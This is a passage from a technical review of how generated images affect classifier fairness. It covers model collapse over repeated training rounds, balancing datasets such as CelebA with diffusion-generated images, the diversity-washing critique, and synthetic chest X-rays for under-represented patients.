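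This happens much more slowly with larger datasets. In a set of 100,000 images, a 1% group has about 1,000 images, and the chance of losing all of them in one round is negligible. Guidance is a bigger danger at that scale because it can shrink a group in every round, however many images there are. Suppose each generator uses a guidance scale of 1.5, its empty prompt produces two groups equally often, and the next generator is trained only on its output. Under the idealised formula for guided weights, each round raises the ratio between the groups to the power of 1.5. The table follows the smaller group in two separate datasets.

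| Round | Smaller group starts at 40% | Smaller group starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 35% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.06% |

The larger minority loses half its share in three rounds, while the smaller one almost vanishes. Real guidance is less regular and sometimes enlarges the smaller group. The same calculation applies to kinds of image within a group, such as unusual poses or settings, so a group's images can become less varied even if the group keeps its share.

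### Effects on groups over several rounds

Alemohammad and colleagues measured the generated images but did not train classifiers on them. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, did both. In their most severe setting, each generator learned from the previous generator's images, and each classifier learned from those images with labels from the previous classifier. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group disappeared from the data. Feeding back only the labels also reduced accuracy and fairness, but by less than when the generated images were fed back too.

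Wyllie and colleagues then tried to reduce the unfairness by balancing each training batch. Their method draws more images than it needs, sorts them by label and group, and fills an equal quota for each combination. This reduced the unfairness, but it works only while the pool still contains enough images of each group. The method fills any shortfall at random, mostly with images of the majority. The researchers also warn that images of a small group may pass through more rounds than others, which exposes them to more labelling errors and faster collapse.

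The results are less alarming when real images stay in the training set. In *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) kept the original dataset and added images from up to three recent generations. They used older generators for two datasets of small pictures, coloured digits and CIFAR, and Stable Diffusion only for the third, Hard ImageNet. None of the other experiments with repeated rounds described here used a text-to-image model, so they provide little evidence about how prompts would affect the outcome.

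On the coloured digits, adding generated images over ten generations usually improved accuracy, and starting with a biased mix of colours did not make bias grow quickly. On CIFAR, the smallest model lost up to 20% of its accuracy, yet several fairness measures improved in models trained from scratch. One was equality of opportunity, which is 1 minus the average difference in accuracy between pairs of subgroups.

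Like the subgroup gap, that score can improve when accuracy falls for every subgroup. If a classifier's accuracy on three subgroups is 90%, 80% and 60%, the pairwise differences are 10, 20 and 30 points, and the score is 0.80. If accuracy falls to 60%, 55% and 50%, the score rises to 0.93. The subgroups in CIFAR are also kinds of object within a broader class, not groups of people. Classifiers pretrained on ImageNet started out more accurate but deteriorated faster, and more of them became less fair.

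Hard ImageNet tests for a different bias, reliance on the background. In its 15 classes, the background is closely tied to the object, so a classifier can do well by recognising the background. Zhang, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the dataset for four generations and trained classifiers on the growing mixtures of real and generated images. To find out what the classifiers relied on, they covered the object and measured how much accuracy dropped. This drop grew over the generations, which suggests that the classifiers came to rely more on the object and less on the background.

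Bias appeared to fall as the quality of the generated images collapsed. Their Fréchet distance from real images rose from 57.6 in the first generation to 186.4 in the third, and accuracy tended to fall in the larger classifiers. Zhang, Liang and colleagues suggest that poor images can weaken a bias by adding noise, as blurred faces may have done in Chen and colleagues' work. To explain why results vary so much, Zhang, Liang and colleagues propose a simple model in which each generation multiplies the bias by a factor that depends on the dataset, the quality and balance of the generated images, and the classifier's capacity to resist bias. A factor of 1.04 increases bias by 48% over ten generations, while a factor of 0.96 reduces it by a third. They call the model a conjecture, and it doesn't predict whether bias will grow or shrink for a given dataset.

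Overall quality scores may not reveal the harmful cases. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that language models repeatedly trained on synthetic biographies developed larger gaps between demographic groups well before the usual signs of collapse appeared. The gaps grew even while the models got better at predicting text. It is not yet known whether image models behave the same way, but monitoring only average accuracy or Fréchet distance would be unwise.

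### Keeping real images and checking generated ones

The most obvious way to protect rare groups is to keep real images of them. Alemohammad and colleagues found that keeping a fixed set of real images only slowed the decline, but adding enough new real images in every generation stopped it. When they used 2,000 new real images of digits and 2,000 generated ones each time, quality settled at the same level regardless of the size of the first training set. In simulations, a modest amount of synthetic data helped, but too much did harm, and stronger guidance lowered the safe amount.

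Later theory is somewhat more favourable to fixed real data. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) cites other researchers' work showing that keeping real data in every round, or accumulating the images from all earlier rounds, can make the decline level off, but the later models still end up worse than the first.

Suppose that half of each training set is the original real images and the other half comes from the latest generator, again with a guidance scale of 1.5. The 10% group from the table above then falls to about 5.7% of the training set and stays there. It makes up only about 1.5% of the generator's own images, so the real images supply nearly all of its examples and keep it from disappearing.

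*Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (2025) reports that adding new real data only partly prevented collapse over five generations on images of digits and celebrity faces. Filtering the generated images gave a better Fréchet distance than other methods that kept the amount of training data fixed, and it avoids the cost of collecting new photographs.

Filters can add information that the generator lacks. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained a small generator on 500 real digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. Without a filter, the generator deteriorated badly. When a verifier trained to tell real digits from generated ones filtered the output, the generator improved until its Fréchet distance was 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on 60,000 real digits. But the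 verifier had learned from those same 60,000 digits, so the improvement depended on real data that reached the generator indirectly.

Their theory predicts that, in a simplified linear model, each round moves the generator closer to the verifier's representation of the data, while the original training images matter less and less. A somewhat biased verifier can therefore improve the generator at first but later keep it from moving past the verifier's errors. A stricter verifier speeds up this process without changing where it ends. Yi and colleagues saw a related problem in the digit experiment, where the verifier rejected harder-to-generate kinds of image more often than the rest.

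Even a small difference in rejection rates compounds over many rounds. If a filter accepts 50% of the images of a large group and 45% of those of a small one, the ratio of small to large falls by a tenth each round. A group that starts at 10% of the images would be down to 3.7% after ten rounds. Yi and colleagues prevented this imbalance among digits by filtering each digit separately and keeping the best tenth of its images. Doing the same for people requires choosing the groups beforehand and labeling them correctly.

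## The case for correcting imbalance with generated images, and its critics

A generator's defaults can skew a dataset, but users can also prompt it for the specific images a dataset lacks. For example, CelebA's roughly 200,000 celebrity photographs include very few blond men, and a generator can produce as many as needed. Supporters argue that such images can make a classifier fairer to people who are rare in the original photographs, even though the generator has its own biases.

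### How added images break a spurious correlation

A spurious correlation is a link between a label and some other feature that helps a model on its training data but has nothing to do with what the label means. In CelebA, for example, hair colour is linked to gender. The table below uses the CelebA training-set counts in *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) to calculate the effect of adding 19,974 generated images of blond men.

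| | Not blond, real | Blond, real | Blond share before | Blond, generated | Blond share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 71,629 | 22,880 | 24.2% | 0 | 24.2% |
| Men | 66,874 | 1,387 | 2.0% | 19,974 | 24.2% |

Before the addition, only one man in 49 is blond, so "not blond" is a classifier's best guess when a man's hair colour is unclear. Mislabelling every blond man would reduce its training accuracy by less than 1%. When Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on CelebA in the ordinary way, its average accuracy on test photographs was 95.5%, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately, was 44.6%. Each group combines a label with the misleading feature, as in "blond men".

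With the generated images added, blond hair is equally common among men and women, so gender no longer helps to predict it. Copying the 1,387 real photographs about 15 times each would also balance the counts, but a classifier could then memorise those particular men.

Other methods need no new images. The best known is Group DRO, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adapted to large neural networks. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, while Group DRO minimises the loss of the group that is doing worst:

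$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\ell(\theta; x, y) \mid g\,\right]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, ℓ is the loss and *g* is the group. A large network can fit every training image, including the few from a rare group, without learning anything that carries over to new images. Group DRO therefore works only with strong restraints on training, such as stopping early. With these restraints, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks. But Group DRO can only give more weight to existing photographs.

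### When "looks generated" becomes a clue

All 19,974 generated images in the example show blond people. Diffusion models leave faint traces in their images, and a classifier that detects these traces can learn to associate them with blond hair while still classifying real men as not blond. Balancing the counts would then not help it recognize blond men in real photos.

Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, prove that adding generated images can never completely remove this kind of problem when one group dominates one class and another group dominates another. In CelebA, for example, 2.0% of the real men and 24.2% of the real women are blond. Adding generated images doesn't change those percentages, so gender remains a useful clue to hair color for any classifier that can tell real images from generated ones, although the theorem doesn't show that a classifier will use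 it. Discarding real photographs until the groups match would avoid the problem, but it would leave only 5,548 of CelebA's 162,770 training images.

Qraitem and colleagues tested how much harm mixing real and generated images does by comparing two ways of mixing them against their own method, synthetic pretraining. This method trains a model first on generated images, with equal numbers from every group, and then on real ones. Each stage contains only one kind of image, so whether an image looks generated can't help predict its label. They made the images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, used the same number for each approach, and varied the majority group's share of each class from 90% to 99.9%. The table gives average results for SpuCo Animals, a dataset of dog and bird images in which each class usually appears against a typical background.

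| Training data | Worst-group accuracy, real images | Worst-group accuracy, generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6% | – |
| Real images plus a balanced generated set | 48.9% | 80.7% |
| Real images with rare groups topped up | 59.5% | 68.7% |
| Balanced generated set first, then real images | 72.6% | 89.2% |

Reversing the order of the last method gave 59.6%, and using only the generated images gave 51.2%.

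Balance within the generated set also mattered. In a test of smile detection on CelebA-HQ, where gender was the misleading feature, worst-group accuracy was 58.9% without generated images. Pretraining on generated images with the same gender skew as the real ones raised it to 69.6%, and pretraining on balanced images raised it to 82.3%. When the prompts did not mention gender, accuracy was 77.6%, nearly 5 points lower than with balanced images, probably because the classifier inherited the imbalance in Stable Diffusion's default output.

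In the classifiers that Qraitem and colleagues trained on mixed data, the features of real and generated images formed separate clusters. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't prove that the classifiers used traces of generation to choose labels. Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*. They used a generator to replace the people in COCO photographs with generated men and women, leaving the surroundings unchanged. One training set combined the original photographs with versions showing the opposite gender. Another contained only generated people. COCO shows more than twice as many men as women, so most of the people added to the mixed set were women.

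Hirota and colleagues then had a generator redraw one random body part, such as a hand, in each real test photograph. A ResNet-50 trained on the mixed set predicted 3.7 men for every woman in the original photographs, but only 1.5 in the altered ones. For a second network, the ratio fell from 3.2 to 0.6. When the ResNet-50 was trained on the set that contained only generated people, the ratio barely changed, from 1.9 to 1.8. The gender mix of the test photographs was the same before and after the edits, so the networks trained on mixed data had evidently learned to associate traces of generation with women.

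The problem also occurs with images that don't show people. *Synthetic Simplicity* (2024) reports that classifiers used the difference between real and generated images as a shortcut when recognising digits and ultrasound views of the heart. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) proposes an alternative to separate training stages. The program that makes a synthetic image records where the target object is, so training can penalise a model for relying on the rest of the picture.

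### Fitting the generator to each group

Unmodified Stable Diffusion doesn't always produce the rare combination. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prompted it for waterbirds on land, and more than half of the images contained water, even with an instruction to leave water out. They therefore fine-tuned the generator on the dataset's own photographs, one group at a time.

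Basu and colleagues tried three forms of fine-tuning. LoRA trains a small number of extra weights and leaves the original network unchanged. DreamBooth trains the generator to link a new word to the subject of a few photographs, so that users can include the word in a prompt to get more pictures of that subject. Its designers intended it for three to five photographs of one thing, such as a particular dog, whereas a group like "blond men" contains many different people. Clustered DreamBooth therefore sorts each group's photographs into clusters of similar images and fine-tunes a separate model on each cluster. They used 20 clusters per group for CelebA and five for UTKFace, a collection of face photographs.

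For each group, they generated 5,000 images and kept the 75% that scored highest with CLIP. At the original level of imbalance, the score combined how well an image matched its label and how closely it resembled the group's real photographs. They trained a ResNet-50 on the balanced generated set, then retrained only its final layer on the real photographs, because retraining the whole network could bring the bias back.

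The task on CelebA was to recognise blond hair, and on UTKFace it was to recognise gender, with age as the misleading feature. Basu and colleagues selected the UTKFace photographs so that about 90% of the females were adults and 90% of the males were children. They also made a severe version of each dataset, in which only one image in a thousand broke the pattern. The table gives worst-group accuracy on real test photographs. SELF is a debiasing method that uses no generated images.

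| Method | CelebA, original | CelebA, severe | UTKFace, 90% skew | UTKFace, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No generated images* | | | | |
| Ordinary training | 47.8% | 31.7% | 74.3% | 31.0% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 27.2% | 81.6% | 30.5% |
| SELF | 83.9% | 45.6% | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| *Generated images* | | | | |
| From Fake to Real | 68.9% | 22.8% | 67.4% | 55.0% |
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion | 76.4% | 77.1% | 62.0% | 67.8% |
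| LoRA | 82.3% | 73.5% | 68.6% | 64.5% |
| DreamBooth | 82.1% | 78.8% | 57.9% | 66.9% |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 84.1% | 81.8% | 76.0% | 60.5% |

Group DRO, which uses no generated images, did best on both datasets at the milder levels of imbalance. On UTKFace, Clustered DreamBooth was the only generative method to beat ordinary training, and by less than 2 points. Group DRO is probably the better first choice for anyone with over a thousand photographs of the rare group, as in CelebA. It also reduced average accuracy less on CelebA, from 94.9% to 92.9%, compared with 88.4% for Clustered DreamBooth.

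The severe versions are the best evidence for generated images. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell to about 30% because there were hardly any photographs of the rare groups to give more weight to, while Clustered DreamBooth lost only about 2 points on CelebA. The generator also had hardly any photographs of blond men to train on. Basu and colleagues fine-tuned it on blond women and then prompted it for men, so its ability to depict men must have come mainly from the upstream data. The two kinds of method also work together. Using Group DRO to fine-tune a classifier already trained on Clustered DreamBooth images raised its severe CelebA result from 27.2% to 64.4%, although retraining only the final layer still did better.

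Fine-tuning the generator did not always help. On the severe version of UTKFace, unmodified Stable Diffusion beat all three fine-tuned versions. Clustered DreamBooth did worst on girls. Many of the images it generated for that group were black and white, and others showed boys or did not resemble the dataset. The low scores for From Fake to Real conflict with the steady results that Qraitem and colleagues reported under severe skew. On CelebA, Qraitem and colleagues tested smile detection instead of hair colour, which may explain part of the difference there, but on UTKFace the task was the same. They also chose the learning rate separately for each level of skew, and Basu and colleagues argue that the method needs too much of this kind of tuning.

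Basu and colleagues also tested training in a single stage. When they pooled the real CelebA photographs with the balanced Clustered DreamBooth images, worst-group accuracy was 48.3%, almost the same as with no generated images. The two-stage method had reached 84.1% with the same images. Pooling was less harmful on Waterbirds, where it gave 77.9% compared with 88.1% for the two-stage method, and made little difference on UTKFace.

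When Basu and colleagues fine-tuned the whole pretrained network on a small, balanced selection of real CelebA photographs, worst-group accuracy reached 88.8%, matching Group DRO. The same step did not help on the smaller datasets.

### Methods that need no group labels

Group DRO and the fine-tuned generators all require a group label for each training photograph, which many datasets lack. *AIM-Fair* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a classifier that has already learned a bias from real photographs without these labels, and fine-tunes it on balanced generated faces. The classifier learns not to rely on gender, as intended, but it also adapts to the look of generated images, which makes it less accurate on real ones.

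Zhao and colleagues try to separate the two effects by updating only some of the network's parameters. They compute the gradient for each parameter, which indicates how training would change it, on three sets of images. *R* is the skewed real set, *S*<sub>1</sub> is a generated set with a similar skew, and *S*<sub>2</sub> is a balanced generated set. Then they take two differences:

$$\Delta_1 = |\,g_R - g_{S_1}|, \qquad \Delta_2 = |\,g_{S_1} - g_{S_2}|$$

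*R* and *S*<sub>1</sub> differ mainly in whether the images are real, so a large Δ<sub>1</sub> means that a parameter is sensitive to how generated images look. *S*<sub>1</sub> and *S*<sub>2</sub> differ mainly in balance, so a large Δ<sub>2</sub> means that a parameter matters for fairness. Fine-tuning changes only parameters with a small Δ<sub>1</sub> and a large Δ<sub>2</sub>.

On a CelebA smile-detection task with a 90% gender skew, this method raised worst-group accuracy from 71.5% to 84.2%. Adding the generated faces to the real ones gave only 73.7%. Fine-tuning every parameter gave 82.7%, so the choice of parameters added only 1.5 points, and most of the gain came from using the generated faces in a separate stage. On a harder task, judging whether a person is young, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 42.0% to 54.9%, which is barely better than guessing.

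*SAGE* finds likely groups automatically by clustering the photographs within each class, and generates more images for the rare clusters. Adding these images to CelebA raised worst-group accuracy only from 44.6% to 49.8%. When Luo and colleagues then retrained the final layer on a separate, balanced set of generated images, worst-group accuracy reached 85.7%, not far below Group DRO's 88.9%. Three research groups have therefore found that adding generated images directly to the CelebA training set, the most obvious way to use them, does little for the group with the lowest accuracy.

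### Diversity-washing

Critics object that balanced counts can hide how little anyone has learned about the people in question. Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, call this diversity-washing. A developer faces justified criticism that a dataset leaves people out, adds synthetic images until the numbers look right, and appears to have solved the problem without observing anyone new. (They also argue that synthetic data can sidestep consent, which is a separate issue.)

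Whitney and Norman's clearest example is FaceSynthetics, a Microsoft dataset of 100,000 computer-generated faces based on scans of 511 people. Only 30 of the scans were of Black men, and several other groups had even fewer. Software can vary the hair, expression and clothing on those 30 faces indefinitely, but even if the dataset contained 10,000 faces of Black men, they would all be based on the same 30 scans. Whitney and Norman describe this as statistical diversity without representational diversity. They also point out that hairstyles and clothes have cultural meanings, and that the dataset's designers published little about how they chose them.

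One of them had run into a related problem while preparing a test of face-recognition systems. With race set to random, the face-generating software returned faces that were evenly split by gender and looked diverse at first glance, but most were white, and the software had no options for Asian people, Middle Eastern people or Black women. A test built on such faces could make a face-recognition system appear accurate for groups that the test hardly covered, and police officers and judges relying on the results would have no easy way to notice.

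Neither example involves a text-to-image generator, which has learned from far more than 511 people, so the comparison is weaker but still applies. Generating 10,000 more images of a group adds no new observations of that group to the generator's training data, and the audits described earlier found that generated images of many places are much less varied than real photographs. DreamBooth is closer to the FaceSynthetics case, because everything it learns about CelebA's blond men comes from at most 1,387 photographs.

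An experiment in *AIM-Fair* shows that balancing a training set can achieve little. Zhao and colleagues trained smile classifiers entirely on generated faces. Every training set had equal numbers of smiling and unsmiling men and women, and the sets differed only in the prompts used to generate them.

| Prompts | Worst-group accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|
| One plain prompt | 43.3% |
| 25 detailed prompts | 69.7% |
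| 50 detailed prompts | 72.2% |
| 50 detailed prompts with varied head poses | 78.5% |

All four sets would have scored perfectly on a count of groups. But the same table supports using generated images to correct imbalance, because better prompts nearly doubled worst-group accuracy without any new photographs.

In *Cheap science, real harm*, Birhane rejects the idea that synthetic data can add diversity at all. One of Birhane's reasons is that human behaviour is too complex and open-ended for a model to capture completely, and nobody can be sure that what a model leaves out is unimportant. People well served by existing systems are especially likely to miss what those systems leave out for others. Synthetic data is "a model of a model", so it passes on the omissions of the original data and adds its own. On this view, offering it as a source of diversity erases marginalised people twice,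 first from the data and then from the process meant to correct it.

As empirical evidence, Birhane cites findings that language models describe African, Asian and Hispanic Americans as more alike than white Americans, and an audit of nearly 4,000 public datasets that found little data from Africa or South America. Most of this evidence concerns language models used in place of human research participants, and its extension to images rests on a general claim about web data. The argument is strong against using a generator to learn what a community is like, but weaker against using generated faces to stop a classifier from confusing hair colour with gender, because that only requires images that break the misleading correlation between the two.

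### What a test on real people has to include

Supporters of generated data have not answered the diversity-washing argument directly, but their experiments suggest a reply, which is that what matters is how well the trained model works for real people in each group, and that this can be tested. In the CelebA experiment by Basu and colleagues, worst-group accuracy on real photographs rose from 47.8% to 84.1%, whether or not the training set deserves to be called diverse. *SynthFaces* (2026), which introduces a large set of generated people balanced by age, race and gender, makes a similar case by reporting smaller gaps between groups in models trained on it. It also concedes much of the critics' point, since it guarantees balance only in the labels, and the variety within each group depends on what the upstream models can generate.

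The reply is a good one for a narrow task, provided that the classifier is tested on real photographs from outside the original dataset. The photographs need to be real because the classifiers that Qraitem and colleagues trained on mixed data scored 9 to 32 points higher for the worst group on generated images than on real ones. They should come from outside the dataset because its test images can have the same gaps as its training images. CelebA's show celebrities in both cases, so testing on them reveals little about how a classifier treats men who are rare in both.

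Overall results for "blond men" can hide failures among older men or men with darker skin, so the test needs finer groups than the ones the developer balanced. Somebody has to decide which differences matter, and Whitney and Norman would give the people concerned more say in that decision. They suggest that communities could create synthetic data about themselves, which would partly answer their own objection. They also object that even a perfect score would not establish whether a face-recognition system should exist.

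A generative method should also have to beat Group DRO, which it often doesn't at moderate imbalance, and the retrieval baseline, which none of these experiments included. Searching LAION for photographs of blond men would add men who aren't in CelebA, without adding traces of generation that a classifier could exploit. Developers who mix generated and real images should repeat Hirota and colleagues' check of whether small generated edits to real test photographs change the predictions.

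Finally, the test groups have to be large enough. CelebA's test set contains only 180 blond men, so differences of 2 or 3 percentage points between methods may be due to chance (the standard error at 84% accuracy is 2.7 points). Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 1,340 real photographs of blond men, nearly as many as in the whole CelebA training set.

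## Medical images: accuracy and fairness for under-represented patients

Scans of rare diseases and of patients from small minorities are hard to collect, and privacy rules make it difficult for hospitals to pool them. Classifiers often work less well for patients missing from their training data, so several research groups have fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on medical images and prompted it to generate images of patients who rarely appear in them. Training classifiers on the generated images has improved accuracy in many tests. It is less clear whether balancing those images by race, sex or age makes classifiers fairer.

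### A balanced set of chest X-rays

Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, using a generator called RoentGen-v2. To build it, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on about 68,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital, together with the radiologists' written conclusions. The original RoentGen was trained on about half as many X-rays, and its prompts described only the medical findings. RoentGen-v2's prompts also give the patient's age, race and sex.

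For each report, Moroianu and colleagues wrote eight prompts, one for each combination of sex and race (Asian, Black, Hispanic or white), with an age close to the real patient's. Three classifiers then checked whether each image matched the sex, race and age in its prompt. If it didn't, the generator made up to three more attempts. This produced 565,154 images. Because the same reports appear with each sex and race, neither sex nor race helps much in predicting the disease.

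### Four ways to train on them

Moroianu and colleagues trained the same type of classifier in four ways: on 66,760 real X-rays, on the generated X-rays, on a mixture of the two, and on the generated X-rays followed by fine-tuning on the real ones. They tested the classifiers on about 137,000 real X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert (Stanford), NIH (Maryland), PadChest (Spain) and VinDr (Vietnam).

The score is the AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random X-ray with a given finding above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

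| Test set | Real only | Generated only | Mixture | Generated, then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | – | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.635 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Synthetic pretraining did best on every test set, although its lead over the mixture on CheXpert was not significant. On the Boston hospital's X-rays, the mixture was no better than real data alone. Generated images alone did slightly worse than real data there, but better on CheXpert and PadChest. The paper's text overstates the CheXpert gain because it compares 0.715 with 0.661, the real-data score for NIH. The real-data score for CheXpert is 0.700, so the gain is 0.015, not 0.054.

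Nine in ten images in the mixture are generated, so real X-rays have little influence on what the classifier learns. Synthetic pretraining instead trains the classifier on generated images first and then on real X-rays alone. This gives the real X-rays more influence and also keeps the classifier from using traces of generation to make predictions.

The first three methods started from a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs, while the fourth started from scratch on generated X-rays. Part of the fourth method's advantage may come from pretraining on X-rays instead of everyday photographs. An important comparison is missing that would have tested this: pretraining on real X-rays from another hospital, such as the 224,000 in CheXpert. It would also have been the closest medical equivalent of the retrieval baseline.

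After pretraining on synthetic images, a classifier needed fewer than 10,000 real X-rays to match one trained on all 66,760. This saves little real data overall, because RoentGen-v2 was itself trained on the full set. Synthetic pretraining could still help another hospital that has few labelled X-rays of its own.

Mixing real and generated images has given weak results elsewhere too. *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025) reports that adding images from the original RoentGen to real X-rays raised the average AUROC only from 0.780 to 0.785, which was not significant. Images from a newer generator, ChexGen, raised it to 0.801.

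A specialised generator may not always be necessary. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) trained pneumonia classifiers on images from general-purpose generators and compared them with classifiers trained on 300 images from RoentGen-v2, a specialised generator. The classifiers did about equally well on one set of real X-rays, but those trained on RoentGen-v2 images did better on another.

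### Missed diagnoses by group

A classifier that reports a healthy chest when the patient is ill can delay treatment. For a group *g*, the underdiagnosis rate is

$$u_g = P(\text{classifier reports no finding} \mid \text{patient in } g \text{ has a finding})$$

and the underdiagnosis gap is the difference between the highest and lowest rates. Moroianu and colleagues report that synthetic pretraining reduced this gap by 19.3%. That figure is an average of six comparisons, and only two of them involve race. The table also shows the gap in AUROC between the best-served and worst-served groups.

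| Test set | Groups | Underdiagnosis gap, real only | Underdiagnosis gap, pretraining | AUROC gap, real only | AUROC gap, pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Sex and race | 0.260 | 0.210 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| CheXpert | Sex and race | 0.123 | 0.099 | 0.051 | 0.038 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Sex and age | 0.614 | 0.519 | 0.110 | 0.104 |
| CheXpert | Sex and age | 0.434 | 0.346 | 0.114 | 0.085 |
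| NIH | Sex and age | 0.349 | 0.269 | 0.210 | 0.168 |
| PadChest | Sex and age | 0.603 | 0.490 | 0.295 | 0.315 |

All six underdiagnosis gaps narrowed, but the evidence is weaker for race than for age. The racial gaps fell by 5.0 and 2.4 percentage points, but the before-and-after 95% confidence intervals overlap in both cases. They are clearly separate only for the age comparisons on CheXpert and PadChest. Large differences also remain. On MIMIC-CXR, the classifier still missed disease 52 percentage points more often in the worst-served group by sex and age than in the best-served one.

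The AUROC gaps changed less consistently. The racial gap on MIMIC-CXR stayed the same, and the age gap on PadChest widened. AUROC improved for nearly every group, but Asian women had no significant gain on MIMIC-CXR. That test included only 166 X-rays of Asian women, so it could easily have missed a modest gain. Their results did improve on CheXpert, which had 886 X-rays of Asian women.

Training on generated images alone gave the smallest underdiagnosis gaps between age groups, so the most accurate method was not the fairest by every measure.

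The results from other hospitals are especially useful because *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) found that fairness achieved on data from the same source as a model's training data does not carry over to data from elsewhere. But all the medical studies described here tested classifiers on stored images. A prospective trial would be needed to show that fewer patients go undiagnosed in practice.

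### What the balance consists of

RoentGen-v2's dataset has 97,903 generated images of Asian patients, but the generator learned from only 2,452 real ones, a ratio of 40 to 1. The ratio is 28 to 1 for Hispanic patients, 11 to 1 for Black patients and 3.5 to 1 for white patients. This comes close to what Whitney and Norman call diversity-washing. The generator can learn how a disease looks from X-rays of other groups, which may be enough for a condition such as fluid around the lungs. But if a disease looks different in Asian patients, the generator could have learned the difference only from those 2,452 real X-rays.

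The generator also failed much more often for Asian patients than its overall scores suggest. In a check before the dataset was made, the race classifier's predictions matched 98% of the prompts, but only 14 of the 1,295 X-rays whose reports supplied those prompts were of Asian patients. When Moroianu and colleagues generated the full dataset, they discarded 58,558 prompts that failed every attempt. The totals for each group imply that about 58,000 of these were for Asian patients, or 37% of that group's prompts. The failure rate for every other group was below 0.2%.

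Moroianu and colleagues attribute most failures to the small number of training images and the lack of direct signs of race in X-rays. Keeping only images that pass a race classifier's check may favour images that are unusually typical of a group, and could make race easier to detect in generated X-rays than in real ones. The filter did not check whether images showed the correct disease. In a separate test, a classifier for five diseases had an AUROC of 0.81 on RoentGen-v2's images and 0.88 on real X-rays, so some generated images probably don't show the disease on their label.

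Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, tested whether such generators can depict demographic groups absent from their training data. The rarest combinations of age, sex and race in the study's MIMIC-CXR training data have 47 to 92 images each, from as few as 26 patients. The researchers removed 16 combinations, eight at a time, retrained RoentGen-v2 on the remaining data, and prompted it for images of the removed groups, such as Asian men over 80.

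Two radiologists who did not know each image's source gave these images an average realism score of 2.36 out of 5, compared with 4.92 for real X-rays and 4.17 for images from CompDiff, the researchers' own generator. CompDiff encodes age, sex and race separately from the medical text, so it can combine what it learned from images of Asian patients with what it learned from images of patients over 80.

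The benefit to classifiers was much smaller. With no groups removed from the generators' training data, classifiers trained only on CompDiff images averaged 0.796 on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 0.785 for those trained only on RoentGen-v2 images. Both generators had low coverage of real X-rays, at 0.139 for CompDiff and 0.084 for RoentGen-v2.

### Does balancing cause the improvement?

Moroianu and colleagues did not try pretraining on an unbalanced generated set, so their results can't separate the effect of balance from the effect of having more images. Other studies suggest both can matter.

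In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) generated chest X-rays, microscope images of tissue and photographs of skin using diffusion models that take diagnostic labels instead of written prompts. They trained the X-ray generator on 201,055 images from CheXpert, then trained a classifier on its output alone. This classifier's average AUROC on NIH was 5.2% higher in relative terms than that of a classifier trained on the real images, and its gap between men and women was 0.031 smaller. On CheXpert, its gap between racial groups was 31.7% smaller.

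These gaps shrank even though the generator received only the diagnosis, with no instruction to balance sex or race. Ktena and colleagues suggest, based mainly on their work on skin, that generated images show conditions in a more typical form. This may make a classifier less likely to rely on details that happen to accompany a disease in one dataset.

The generated tissue images were balanced by hospital, because laboratories stain tissue differently. Training with these images and random colour changes raised accuracy at an unfamiliar hospital by 48.5% compared with using neither. But accuracy was only 3.2% higher than with colour changes alone, so that much simpler method would have given about nine tenths of the gain.

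An unbalanced generator can also do harm. *FairGen* (2026) reports that classifiers trained with ordinary Stable Diffusion images worked better for majority groups on skin photographs and brain scans. The classifiers scored 0.76 for women and 0.71 for men on chest X-rays. The paper's method, which adjusts the generator using physicians' preferences, raised the score for men to 0.74.

The most direct test of balance comes from Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, a July study of CT scans of lungs with and without COVID-19. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 62,829 slices (single cross-sections from a scan) and generated two sets of images. One had 40,000 slices, with 2,000 for every combination of sex, age group and diagnosis, while the other kept the proportions of the real training data.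 They scored classifiers by the Matthews correlation coefficient:

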